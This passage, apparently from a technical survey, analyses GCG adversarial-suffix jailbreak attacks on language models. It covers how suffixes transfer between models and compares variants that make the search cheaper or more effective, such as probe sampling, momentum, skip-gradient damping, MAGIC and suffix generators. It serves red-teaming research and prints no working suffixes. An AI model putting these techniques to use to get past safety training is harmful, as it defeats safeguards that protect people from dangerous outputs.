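To make a suffix work on several models, Algorithm 2 adds up gradients and losses across models as well as requests. The models need the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, because adding their one-hot gradients makes sense only if the entries refer to the same tokens. If entry 500 meant "lamp" in one model and "tram" in the other, the sum would not be a valid score for either word. The models' embeddings can differ. Meade and colleagues could not combine Google's Gemma models or the Starling chat models with Llama-2 because the tokenisers were different. The restriction applies only to the search, since an attacker can submit the finished suffix as text to any model.

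Zou and colleagues trained two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third on these plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tested the suffixes on the closed models of 2023 with 388 other requests. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8 per cent of the requests and GPT-4 with 8.0 per cent. The best single suffix raised these rates to 47.4 and 34.5 per cent. They also measured an ensemble, counting a request as a success if any of the three suffixes, or all three joined together, worked on it. The ensemble reached 86.6 per cent on GPT-3.5, 46.9 per cent on GPT-4 and 2.1 per cent on Claude 2.

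One likely reason for the high rate on GPT-3.5 is that Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Research on images had already found that attacks transfer more easily between a model and another trained on its outputs. Transfer also depended on when the search stopped. In the run on four models, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search, as the loss dropped quickly, then declined. The suffix had begun to overfit to the four source models, and further improvements on them didn't carry over to others.

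Ordinary GCG suffixes transferred poorly to later models. Huang and colleagues tried suffixes found on Llama-3 on 50 held-out requests, and the success rate was 20 per cent on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2 per cent on GPT-4o and zero on GPT-4. (A loss that also suppresses refusals raised the rate on GPT-4o to 22 per cent.)

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took prompt injection attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B and tested them on other models. They worked roughly 22 to 36 per cent of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, universal suffixes worked 7.7 per cent of the time and suffixes fitted to one task worked 1.9 per cent of the time.

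### The dispute over universality

Meade and colleagues seem to contradict Huang and colleagues, partly because they use "universal" differently. Meade and colleagues use it mainly for suffixes that work on many models, and their title says that triggers, their name for GCG suffixes, are not universal. Huang and colleagues use it mainly for suffixes that work on many requests, and they call suffixes "inherently universal", even when trained on one request.

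Meade and colleagues tested 13 open models. They trained suffixes on 25 requests from a less repetitive subset of AdvBench, scored the responses with a judge model, and measured how much the suffixes raised the attack success rate above each model's rate without a suffix. With the combinations of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, the average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling. Suffixes did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 in either direction. Three suffixes trained directly on the 13B version raised the success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points. But Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, and on several models with weaker safety training their suffixes generalised well to new requests, including requests on different subjects.

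In a 2026 study by Eddoubi and colleagues, the success of transferred suffixes depended heavily on the target model. They also tried each suffix on the same request with the other four models, again using GPT-4 as the judge. The table counts an attack as successful if it worked with the suffix placed either before or after the request.

| Optimised on | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
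|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 12% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 46% | 43% | 0% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 13% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 5% | 59% | 41% | 73% |
| Vicuna-7B | 12% | 1% | 44% | 0% | 97% |

No suffix from another model worked on Llama-2, while more than half worked on Vicuna. The Vicuna result is partly due to the generous counting, since transfer was between 15 and 25 per cent with the tokens only at the end. Vicuna also answers some harmful requests without any suffix. Meade and colleagues put this at 8 per cent of the AdvBench subset.

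A model that is easy to attack directly can still resist suffixes optimized on other models. Of the suffixes optimized on Qwen2.5, 46 per cent worked against it, but almost none from other models did. DeepSeek was more vulnerable to suffixes optimized on Qwen2.5 than to those optimized on DeepSeek itself, which supports the view that GCG often fails to find better suffixes that exist.

On transfer between models, the three studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Huang and colleagues also found that transfer to Llama-2 and Llama-3 stayed fairly low. Their high figures, such as 94 per cent on Vicuna and 92 per cent on a Mistral model, belong to the best suffix out of 50. Meade and colleagues report the average of three. Huang and colleagues estimate that fewer than one suffix in ten is strongly universal and transferable. If the share is 5 per cent, the chance of finding at least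 one is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% with three suffixes

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% with fifty

The share could differ for suffixes trained on 25 requests, but the calculation shows how both groups could be right. Meade and colleagues considered the search unreliable if most runs failed to find a good suffix, but did not deny that transferable suffixes exist. An attacker who can run the search many times needs only one transferable suffix.

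Larger samples confirm that the typical suffix is much weaker than the best. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examined 1,200 suffixes, each fitted to one request on Gemma 2 2B. Most worked beyond that request, but the threshold for this was only 2 per cent of the instructions tested. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on four models. Some suffixes failed on the question they were generated for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between two questions was a weak predictor of whether a suffix would transfer. In a smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary GCG suffixes worked in only about 1.4 per cent of 40,000 suffix-question pairs.

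Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to a small Qwen model, which was easier to attack, than in the other direction. Transfer can therefore depend on the source model as well as the target.

The reason some models are resistant is less settled. Meade and colleagues attribute it to preference optimisation, training in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. They compared models trained this way with models that had only learned to imitate good replies. Across five benchmarks, one of the imitating models gave harmful answers to 0.2 per cent of requests without a suffix, fewer than the preference-trained Starling model, yet GCG broke it within a few steps. But Liu and colleagues reached a success rate of 81.2 per cent on another version of Starling with multi-request GCG. The two studies used different versions, requests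 and judges, but the second result makes it hard to credit preference optimisation alone.

A suffix found on one model can also be a useful starting point for a search on another, even if it doesn't work there directly. Liu and colleagues ran the first stage of DeGCG, which targets only the first token, on a Mistral model and the second stage on Llama-2. The final suffix worked on 28.9 per cent of test requests, about halfway between ordinary GCG and DeGCG with both stages on Llama-2. The second stage still requires the target model's weights, so this kind of transfer speeds up attacks on open models but can't be used directly on closed ones.

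## Cutting the cost of the search

GCG spends nearly all its compute on exact tests. If one forward pass counts as one unit of work, a backward pass counts as two, the estimate that *Claudini* uses. The gradient takes one pass of each kind, or 3 units per step, while 512 tests take 512 units. The gradient's share of a default step is therefore

3 / (3 + 512) ≈ 0.6%

Halving the number of candidate suffixes tested would make each step almost twice as fast, whereas eliminating the time spent computing the gradient would speed it up by less than 1 per cent.

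A faster step doesn't always make a cheaper attack. If all runs have the same length, then

cost per success = cost per step × steps per run / success rate

so a change that halves the cost of a step gains nothing if it also halves the success rate. The cost per request can behave differently again. An attacker with many requests can pay a large cost once, for instance to find a universal suffix, and then spend very little on each further request.

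### Probe sampling

Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of tests by letting a much smaller language model, the draft model, do most of the screening. In their main experiments the draft model was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the model under attack was usually Llama-2-7B-Chat, with about 7 billion. GCG draws its 512 candidate suffixes as usual, and probe sampling then works as follows:

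1. The draft model computes a loss for all 512 candidates.
2. The target model computes the loss for 32 of them, picked at random. These are the probe set.
3. The program measures how well the two models agree on the ranking of those 32.
4. It keeps the candidates with the lowest draft losses. The better the agreement, the fewer it keeps.
5. The target model tests the survivors, and the search adopts the best suffix from the survivors and the probe set.

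The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

α = 1 − 6 Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

where k is the size of the probe set and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. If the models rank four candidates identically except for swapping the first two, Σd² is 2 and α is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Unrelated rankings give about 0. (The formula printed in the paper has a 3 in place of the 6, which would give unrelated rankings about 0.5, but the accompanying code uses the standard version.)

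The number of survivors is (1 − α) · B / R, where R is a constant that Zhao and colleagues set to 8. With a batch of 512 and an agreement of 0.75, that makes

(1 − 0.75) · 512 / 8 = 16

The target model then runs at most 48 tests, 32 on the probe set and 16 on the survivors, instead of 512. Agreement with GPT-2 averaged 0.45, which leaves about 35 survivors and 67 tests. Even at an agreement of zero, the program keeps only 64 candidates. The draft model's ranking is then useless, so the search is ordinary GCG that tests fewer than 100 random candidates.

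A small probe set can be informative because all the candidates in a batch differ from the same suffix by one token. But the agreement varies considerably from batch to batch, so the program measures it at every step. On 100 validation requests, this adaptive rule succeeded 85 per cent of the time, while fixed values of α gave 70 to 81 per cent.

The table shows results on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 100 AdvBench behaviours. Each behaviour had a separate search, and a keyword check was used to count successes. Annealing means sometimes accepting a worse suffix. The last column applies the formula for cost per success to runs of 500 steps.

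| Search | Seconds per step | Success rate | Minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 9.2 | 69% | 111 |
| GCG with annealing | 2.7 | 68% | 33 |
| Probe sampling | 2.6 | 81% | 27 |
| Probe sampling with annealing | 1.6 | 74% | 18 |

Probe sampling made each step 3.5 times as fast by itself and 5.6 times as fast with annealing. On Vicuna, the speedups were 2.1 and 3.2 times. When Zhao and colleagues added annealing to ordinary GCG, the number of arithmetic operations per step fell by three quarters. Accepting a worse suffix doesn't reduce the work in a step, so the annealed runs probably also tested fewer candidates.

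Probe sampling speeds up the search less than a count of passes would predict. By that count, the gradient takes 3 units, the target model's tests take about 67, and GPT-2's 512 tests should take about 9, since GPT-2 has less than a fiftieth of Llama-2's parameters. The total of 79 is less than a sixth of the original 515. In the measured timings, however, GPT-2 took about as long to score all 512 candidates as Llama-2 took to score 32, so the draft model actually took well over 9 units. Running the two calculations in parallel keeps some of that time from adding to the total.

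### Why the filtered search succeeded more often

Surprisingly, a search that skips most of its tests succeeds on 81 per cent of requests, while the full search succeeds on 69 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the filter adds useful randomness, much as training a neural network on small random batches of data adds noise that can improve results. This is plausible for GCG, which can get stuck at a local minimum.

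The paper also reports an experiment on the validation requests in which the probe set contained all 512 candidates. The target model then tested every candidate and the search took the best, exactly as in ordinary GCG, so the filter could have no effect. The success rate was 87 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the paper's ordinary GCG run. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large on 100 requests, so the two programs must have differed in some other way. That difference may also account for much of the gap between 81 and 69 per cent.

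Comparing the success rates of 87 per cent with the full probe set and 85 per cent with the usual 32 candidates isolates the filter's effect. On that evidence, probe sampling takes about a quarter of the time with little or no loss in success rate, but the noise doesn't improve the search.

The success rates also call for caution because seven of the eight that the paper lists for ordinary GCG in its main tests are identical to those Zou and colleagues had published. The exception is the 69 per cent figure, which was 56 in the original. Some of the other comparisons may therefore be between new runs of probe sampling and old published results for GCG.

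The choice of draft model mattered more than the amount of agreement. Flan-T5, a Google model, agreed best with Llama-2, at 0.61, but gave the lowest success rate of the seven draft models, 57 per cent. Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of Llama-2, had the lowest agreement, at 0.35, and the highest success rate, 91 per cent. The draft model only has to recognise a few of the best candidates, and a correlation over a random sample is weak evidence that it can. High agreement also leaves fewer candidates, about 25 with Flan-T5 and 42 with Sheared-LLaMA, so a misleadingly high score makes the search more likely to discard the best ones.

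### Predicting the gradient

Gradient prediction removes the backward pass, which seems to take almost none of the search's compute. Ciosek and colleagues fitted a linear formula that estimates the gradient at the suffix positions from the model's internal representations at layer 18. GCG then uses the estimate to fill its candidate pools and tests the candidates as before.

The estimates are rough. In related attacks that altered embeddings directly, the predicted slopes had the right sign only 59 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This was apparently accurate enough for GCG. On HarmBench requests, the success rate on Llama-2-7B was 17.2 per cent with the exact gradient and 19.4 per cent with the predicted one. On Qwen2.5-3B, the rates were 49.4 and 50.9 per cent. These differences are within the margin of error. On both models, the predicted gradient gave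 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second as the exact one.

This is hard to reconcile with the number of passes. If the method still needs one forward pass to make its prediction, a step with B tests takes B + 1 units instead of B + 3, and the expected speed-up is (B + 3) / (B + 1).

| Tests per step | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|
| 512 | 1.004 |
| 20 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 |

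Ciosek and colleagues don't state their search batch size, saying only that they used "the default batch size from the GCG implementation". The original experiments used 512, but the running times make that unlikely here. The reported speed for Llama-2-7B implies roughly 0.4 seconds per step with the exact gradient, whereas Zhao and colleagues took 9.2 seconds per step with 512 tests on the same type of graphics processor. Ciosek and colleagues used a shorter suffix and a shorter target string, but those differences could hardly make a step more than twenty times as fast.

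A small batch would explain most of the discrepancy. A graphics processor can run a few dozen short tests in parallel in little more time than one, so the backward pass could take a large share of the running time while being a small share of the arithmetic. With 512 tests the processor is fully occupied, and gradient prediction should save very little. The reported gain therefore probably applies to small searches like the paper's, which ran for only 25 steps with pools of 64 tokens.

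Such short runs also affect how to interpret successes per second. An attack that takes one second and succeeds on 5 per cent of requests has the same throughput as one that takes ten seconds and succeeds on 50 per cent. Someone collecting many adversarial examples, for instance to train a model against them, may not care which requests they come from. For an attacker with one particular request, the second attack is far better unless each rerun of the first has a new chance of success.

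Training the predictor also takes compute. For HarmBench, Ciosek and colleagues ran GCG for 25 steps on each of 80 requests and recorded the suffix at each stage. They added seven randomly altered copies of every recorded suffix, which made 16,640 examples, each with an exact gradient. If prediction halves the time of a run, an attacker has to run at least 160 attacks to save as much time as those 80 runs took, and more to make up for computing the extra gradients. A different model or loss requires a new predictor.

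### Smaller batches and reused computation

Shrinking the search batch evenly from 512 to 64 over a run brings the average down to 288 tests per step, 44 per cent fewer than with a fixed batch of 512. But the batches are then smallest late in the run, when helpful swaps may be rarest. If one swap in a thousand would lower the loss, a random batch of 64 has about a 6 per cent chance of containing one, compared with 40 per cent for a batch of 512. Several small batches would together find as many helpful swaps as one large batch, but Algorithm 1 can move to a worse suffix whenever a batch contains none, which can undo earlier progress. A shrinking batch is therefore safer with a rule that rejects swaps that raise the loss.

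ACG, a variant that the company Haize Labs released in 2024, also changes its settings on a schedule during the run. Haize Labs described the attack as "38x faster" in the title of its announcement, but on the random target strings in *Claudini*, ACG ended with a higher average loss than ordinary GCG for the same compute.

Li and colleagues' Faster-GCG cut the number of tests per request from about 256,000 to 32,000 by choosing the swaps more carefully. The running time fell by a factor of seven, close to the eightfold reduction in tests, as expected when testing takes up most of the running time.

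Prefix caching also reduces the computation for each test without changing the result. It stores the calculations for everything before the suffix and reuses them. Because the work in a forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens processed, caching saves most when the text before the suffix is long. Suppose the opening of the template and the request take up 40 tokens, the suffix 20, and the end of the template and the target string another 20. Caching reduces each test from 80 tokens to 40, which halves the work. With a 400-token system prompt in front, it reduces each test from 480 tokens to 40, a factor of twelve.

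The search follows the same path with or without the cache, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the cache saves the same fraction of computation per success as per step. A program could in principle save more by also caching the suffix tokens before the changed position, which number 19 when the swap is at the last of 20 positions. But the candidates in a batch change different positions, which makes them awkward to process together.

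### Training a generator

All of these methods run a new search for every request. Liao and Sun's AmpleGCG instead trains a language model to write suffixes. Its training examples were the successful suffixes that GCG had tested during its searches, each paired with the request it had worked on. Given a new request, the generator writes suffixes without computing a gradient or a target loss. Liao and Sun reported that it could produce 200 suffixes in four seconds.

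If C is the one-off cost of the searches and the training, and c is the cost of generating and trying suffixes for one request, the average cost over n requests is

C / n + c

For a single request, this is less efficient than running GCG, because C includes many GCG runs. For thousands of requests, C / n becomes small, though the attacker still has to try the suffixes on the target model. If GCG rarely succeeds on a model, the method has few examples to learn from.

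AdvPrompter, which Paulus and colleagues published the same year, trains a generator without examples from GCG. It alternates between searching for suffixes that lower the target loss and training the generator on the ones it finds, so the generator's suggestions guide the next search. That search uses the target model's token probabilities but not its gradients. The suffixes read like ordinary language, so a perplexity filter is less likely to catch them than GCG's random-looking strings.

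## Changing how swaps are chosen

Probe sampling and smaller batches reduce the number of tests in each GCG step. Other variants change which swaps the search tests and how it uses the results. Their developers mostly measured them on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 50 or 100 requests, so a gap of a few percentage points may represent only one or two requests.

### Several swaps in one step

Ordinary GCG tests 512 swaps in a step and keeps one. Other swaps in the batch may also have lowered the loss, but the search discards them. Multi-coordinate GCG, the variant of Jia and colleagues, tries to use them as well. It tests single swaps as usual and then adds three steps:

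1. Sort the single-swap suffixes by loss and keep the best seven.
2. Merge them cumulatively, so that the first merger contains the best swap, the second contains the best two, and so on.
3. Test each merger and adopt the one with the lowest loss.

Suppose the suffix is "a b c d", with a loss of 5.4. The three best swaps replace c with X (loss 4.7), a with Y (5.0), and b with Z (5.2). The table gives invented losses for the mergers.

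| Swaps merged | Suffix | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| X | a b X d | 4.7 |
| X and Y | Y b X d | 4.3 |
| X, Y and Z | Y Z X d | 4.9 |

The search adopts "Y b X d". Z lowers the loss by itself but raises it when combined with the other two, so the mergers need exact tests as well. The first merger is the best single swap, so a step never ends with a higher loss than ordinary GCG would reach from the same batch. Seven extra tests add only 1.4 per cent to a batch of 512.

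The method tries a single chain of combinations, so it never tests Y and Z without X. If two of the seven swaps change the same position, the worse one overwrites the better one. The method can still find some pairs that a single-swap search has no basis for choosing. With the earlier loss (1 − pq)², neither swap changes the loss by itself, but if both are among the best seven, one of the combinations will contain both.

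In a test on one request, multi-coordinate updates brought the loss down in about 400 steps, compared with about 2,000 for ordinary GCG. Over 50 AdvBench requests, they raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54 to 72 per cent and cut the average number of iterations from 510 to 418.

Changing several tokens at once doesn't always combine well with other changes. When Xu and colleagues added it to TAO-Attack, the success rate fell from 100 to 85 per cent and the average number of iterations rose from 243 to 325. They suggest that it overshoots when the method keeps switching between two losses. All the success rates in this group of experiments are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests a sample of only 20 requests, so the drop may represent just three requests.

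### Starting from an easier request

Jia and colleagues also noticed that some requests are much easier to break than others. They first search for a suffix on an easy request from the fraud category, then start the search for every other request with that suffix instead of filler. A suffix fitted to one request often works on others, and even if it fails on a new request, it may need only a few changes.

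By itself, the borrowed start raised the success rate from 54 to 68 per cent and cut the average number of iterations from 510 to 64. With multi-coordinate updates and a changed target string added, the success rate rose to 100 per cent and the average fell to 55 iterations.

These averages apparently leave out the search on the easy request. Xu and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, spent 1,000 iterations on it. Spread over 50 requests, that search adds 20 iterations to each, and the average is still far below 510. For an attacker with only one request, the search would probably use up all the iterations it saved.

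The complete method depends heavily on this start. In the fixed-start comparison by Xu and colleagues, the method without it succeeded on 68 per cent of requests and needed 604 iterations on average. The choice of filler made little difference, with success rates between 60 and 65 per cent when starting from exclamation marks, at signs or hash signs.

### Averaging gradients over time

GCG discards the old gradient in every step, and a token's score can change a lot from one step to the next. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, smooth these changes with momentum, a standard technique for training neural networks. Their method, MAC, ranks tokens by a running average m of the one-hot gradients:

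m ← μ · m + (1 − μ) · g

Here g is the gradient at the current step, and μ is a constant between 0 and 1. At μ = 0, the method is ordinary GCG. At μ = 0.6, the current gradient has a weight of 0.4, the previous one 0.24, and the one before that 0.144.

Suppose "lamp" scores −3, +3 and −3 in three successive steps, while "cloud" scores −2 each time. In the third step, GCG ranks "lamp" first. With μ = 0.6, MAC's running average is −1.56 for "lamp" and −2 for "cloud", so MAC ranks "cloud", the token with the steadier score, first.

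Averaging can also preserve an outdated score. With the earlier loss (1 − p − q)², changing p brings the slope at q from −2 to 0, but the running average would still be −1.2. Momentum should therefore help most when the gradients vary for reasons unrelated to the suffix. This happens in MAC's search for a universal suffix, which goes through the training requests in turn and uses one request's gradient and loss for each update. The running average then combines information from several requests.

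The results fit this explanation. When Zhang and Wei ran a separate 20-step search for each request on Vicuna, MAC at μ = 0.6 succeeded on 76.0 per cent of requests and GCG on 75.0 per cent, as judged by a keyword check. That difference is well within the variation between runs. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Jia and colleagues measured 56 per cent for MAC and 54 per cent for GCG, a difference of one request in 50. For universal suffixes on Vicuna, the best suffix found during a run worked on 86.1 per cent of requests with MAC and 72.7 per cent with GCG. These are averages of five runs, with standard deviations of 9 and 15 points, and Zhang and Wei chose the best μ using the same tests, so the true gain could be much smaller. On Mistral, the averages were 82.5 per cent with MAC and 80.3 per cent with GCG.

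### Damping part of the gradient

Skip-gradient GCG, by Li, Guo and colleagues, changes the gradient calculation itself. Models such as Llama-2 consist of a long series of blocks, and each block adds something to the numbers it receives. If z is the input to a block, the output is

z + R(z)

The first term reaches the next block unchanged through a skip connection. The second comes from a residual branch, which does the block's actual computation. For a single number, the slope of the output with respect to z is 1 + R′(z). Skip-gradient GCG replaces this with

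1 + γ · R′(z)

and sets γ to 0.5. If R′(z) is −0.4 in two successive blocks, the true slope through both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while the damped one is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The damping compounds in a deep model. A path through ten residual branches counts for only 0.5¹⁰ of its true weight, or about a thousandth.

Damping deliberately makes the gradient inaccurate, but this affects only the ranking of tokens, not the exact tests. Li, Guo and colleagues borrowed the idea from attacks on image classifiers, where damping the residual branches helps an attack transfer to another model.

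They offer two observations to explain why it helps here. In most blocks of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from the skip connection and the residual branch pointed in partly opposite directions, so each reduced the other's effect. They also changed a random token in the prompt and inserted the resulting values into either the skip connection or the residual branch. The loss changed much more when the values went into the skip connection, so a swap seems to affect the output mainly through the skip connections.

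In a small search with 4 candidate tokens per position and 20 tests per step, damping raised the share of outputs that exactly matched the target string from 54 to 72 per cent. The success rate measured by HarmBench's classifier rose from 38 to 62 per cent. When Li, Guo and colleagues damped the skip connections instead, both rates fell to zero.

They gained more by also replacing the gradient at one token partway through the model with the overall movement of that token's internal representation since the start of the search. With both changes, each suffix took 3 minutes, the model produced the exact string for 87 per cent of requests, and the classifier counted 68 per cent as successes. Ordinary GCG with its default settings took 85 minutes per suffix and reached 60 per cent for exact strings and 44 per cent for successes.

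### Correcting for distance and direction

GCG's ranking favours tokens with distant embeddings, whose estimated effect is least reliable. Faster-GCG, by Li, Li and colleagues, adds a penalty for distance:

g(v) + λ · ‖E(v) − E(a)‖

where a is the current token, v is the replacement, the bars denote the length of the step between their embeddings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. TAO-Attack instead scores the direction of the step, whatever its length. If δ = E(v) − E(a), the direction score is

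−G · δ / (‖G‖ · ‖δ‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of steepest descent. It is 1 when the step points exactly in that direction and 0 when the two are at right angles.

The table shows both scores for the earlier example, where the current token was A. Lower is better for the estimate and the penalised score, and higher is better for the direction score.

| Token | True change | GCG's estimate | With penalty, λ = 3 | Direction score |
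|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −1.75 | −3 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| D | −1.5 | −2 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| E | −0.75 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| C | +2 | −8 | 1.49 | 0.89 |
| F | +3 | +2 | 5.00 | −0.71 |

The penalty moves the distant token C from first place to fourth, its correct place, and leaves only the top two tokens out of order. The direction score moves C to third.

TAO-Attack keeps the k tokens with the highest direction scores and then draws from them at random. A token's probability is proportional to exp(S / T), where S is the estimated drop in the loss and T is a constant that Xu and colleagues set to 0.5. With k = 2 in the example, only D and B remain, and the search draws B 88 per cent of the time. With k = 3, C also remains, and because its estimated drop is 8, the search would draw it more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The second stage thus favours long steps again unless the first stage has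 removed the misleading tokens.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this ranking raised the success rate of a GCG search with a longer target string from 55 to 65 per cent. Drawing tokens by their estimated drop without the direction filter left the success rate at 55 per cent, so the filter seems to account for the gain. The ranking also raised the success rate of multi-coordinate GCG from 65 to 75 per cent and cut its average number of iterations from 582 to 496. If these tests used only 20 requests, each gain in success rate represents two more successful requests.

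Faster-GCG makes two changes besides the penalty. First, it draws higher-ranked tokens more often. GCG gives each token in a pool of 32 about a 3 per cent chance of being drawn, while Faster-GCG gives the top-ranked token about 29 per cent. Second, it records every suffix it has tested so that it never tests one twice. Li, Li and colleagues tried combinations of the three changes on Llama-2-7B with the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, testing 64 suffixes at each step. The score averages two judge models' harmfulness grades and uses the best of ten suffixes for each request.

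| Changes to GCG | Average lowest loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.350 | 58.2% |
| Penalty, no repeats | 0.309 | 63.9% |
| Weighted draws, no repeats | 0.347 | 59.2% |
| Penalty, weighted draws | 0.563 | 42.2% |
| All three | 0.268 | 66.0% |

Removing the record of tested suffixes hurt the search most. Ordinary GCG seldom repeats a test, but a search that concentrates on a few candidates will keep drawing the same ones. The record also stops the search from alternating between two suffixes near a local minimum, because the search can't return to a suffix it has just left.

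The penalty's own contribution is less clear. According to the printed algorithm, Faster-GCG fills each pool using the ordinary gradient and applies the penalty only when ranking the tokens inside it. In the second row, every token in a pool has an equal chance of being chosen, so that ranking would make no difference. Either the code also uses the penalty to fill the pools, or the improvement in that row came from avoiding repeats and from chance.

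Choosing better swaps matters less when the search tests more candidates per step. With 512 tests per step, GCG scored 65.5 per cent and Faster-GCG 67.2 per cent.

### Choosing which positions to change

GCG spreads its tests evenly over the suffix, even if swaps at some positions are unlikely to help. In *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) looked at the gradient score of the token already in each position. Over 1,000 iterations, the swap GCG chose usually replaced a token whose score was positive. Their method, MAGIC, therefore changes only positions where the current token's score is positive.

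The estimated change in loss, g(v) − g(a), helps to explain the pattern, because a high score g(a) for the current token makes any given replacement look better. GCG ignores g(a), while MAGIC uses it crudely to compare positions. Suppose the current token scores 1 at one position and the best replacement scores −1, for an estimated change of −2. At another position, the scores are −1 and −6, for a change of −5. MAGIC would rule out the second position, although its estimated drop in loss is larger.

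MAGIC also changes several tokens at once. If j positions qualify, each copy of the suffix gets new random tokens at √j of them, so nine qualifying positions mean three swaps per copy. This needs no extra tests, whereas multi-coordinate GCG has to test its mergers. But MAGIC combines swaps without first testing them individually. If one swap in ten lowers the loss, a batch of 512 single swaps contains about 51 helpful ones, while only one three-swap copy in a thousand would consist entirely of helpful swaps. A copy with one very good swap can still be chosen if the other two don't cancel its effect.

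On Llama-2-7B-Chat, MAGIC succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for GCG, and was up to 1.5 times as fast. The paper's introduction gives 80 per cent, but the abstract and results table give 74. In that table, multi-coordinate GCG's update rule alone reached 72 per cent, which is one fewer success in 50 requests. GCG already succeeded at least 92 per cent of the time on Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral, so those models are a poor test of MAGIC.

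*Mask-GCG* (2025) removes positions from the suffix. It learns a mask that indicates how much each token contributes, then prunes tokens with little effect. On average, it cut suffix length by 7.5 per cent, or one or two tokens from a 20-token suffix, and running time by 16.8 per cent, without lowering the success rate. The shorter input can't explain all of the time saving, because the suffix is only part of what the model processes. *Mask-GCG* also classed about 83 per cent of suffix tokens as having a high impact, so few positions seem to be removable.

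### Annealing and restarts

Annealing can free a search from a poor local minimum by sometimes accepting a worse candidate, usually less often as the search goes on. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* introduces T-GCG, which adds randomness at two points in each step.

It first fills the candidate pools by drawing tokens from the whole vocabulary, with probabilities proportional to exp(−g / T₁). A token outside GCG's usual pool can therefore get in, though this becomes rarer as T₁ falls by 4 per cent per step. After the exact tests, T-GCG picks the next suffix with probabilities proportional to

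exp(−Δ / T₂)

where Δ is the difference between a suffix's loss and the lowest loss in the batch. In the earlier toy batch, the losses were 4.7, 5.1, 5.6 and 6.0. With T₂ = 0.5, T-GCG would choose these suffixes 59, 27, 10 and 4 per cent of the time.

The paper's settings make the choice much less random, so T-GCG chooses mainly between suffixes with nearly equal losses. T₂ is the current loss multiplied by α, which is either 0.005 or 0.01. At α = 0.005, a suffix whose loss is 0.5 per cent above the best is about 37 per cent as likely to be chosen as the best one. A suffix whose loss is 5 per cent above the best is less than a twenty-thousandth as likely.

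On Llama 3.2 1B, T-GCG with α = 0.005 raised the success rate, as measured by a keyword check, from 68.7 to 73.6 per cent, averaged over ten runs. When GPT-4o judged success instead, T-GCG's rate was 37.8 per cent, compared with 39.9 per cent for GCG. Doubling α lowered T-GCG's rate under GPT-4o to 31.8 per cent. A little randomness therefore did no clear harm, but more made the attack worse. Zhao and colleagues' tests of annealing on Llama-2 also showed no gain in success rate.

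Restarting the search is a simpler way to escape a poor minimum. Li, Guo and colleagues ran GCG ten times on the same ten AdvBench requests and tested each universal suffix on the other 510. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate ranged from 0.4 to 55.8 per cent and averaged 26.7, so keeping the best of the ten suffixes would have given about twice the average success rate. Their improved gradients raised the average to 60.3 per cent but hardly narrowed the range, which ran from 35.2 to 86.9 per cent, so restarts are still useful when swaps are ranked better.

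Ten restarts take ten times as much computation as one run of the same length, but the runs can be short. At the speeds Li, Guo and colleagues measured on single requests, 28 small searches fit into the time of one default search.

### A relaxation that tightens gradually

Adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC), published in 2024, drops token swaps and returns to continuous relaxation. As in GBDA, the model receives a weighted mixture of token embeddings at each suffix position. The weights are dense at first, meaning that many tokens can have a weight above zero. As ADC follows the gradient, it gradually allows fewer tokens at each position, at a pace that depends on its progress, until only one remains. *TACS* (2026), a paper on choosing suffix candidates, credits this approach with making the search more efficient.

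Older relaxation methods usually round at the end, when the search can no longer correct any increase in loss that rounding causes. In the earlier "cat" and "dog" example, where the loss was (d − 1)² for a total weight d on "dog", rounding all three positions at once raised the loss from 0 to 1.

A simplified version of ADC could restrict one position at a time:

| Step | Weights on "dog" | Loss |
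|---|---|---|
| Start with mixtures | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| Force the first position to "cat" | 0, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Adjust the other two | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Force the second position to "cat" | 0, 0, 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Adjust the third | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Each restriction raises the loss, but the search can still adjust the remaining mixtures to compensate. It ends with real tokens and a loss of 0.

Each step of gradual tightening also takes little compute. A relaxation can update all its weights after one forward and one backward pass, so it can make about 170 updates with the compute of one GCG step that tests 512 candidate swaps.

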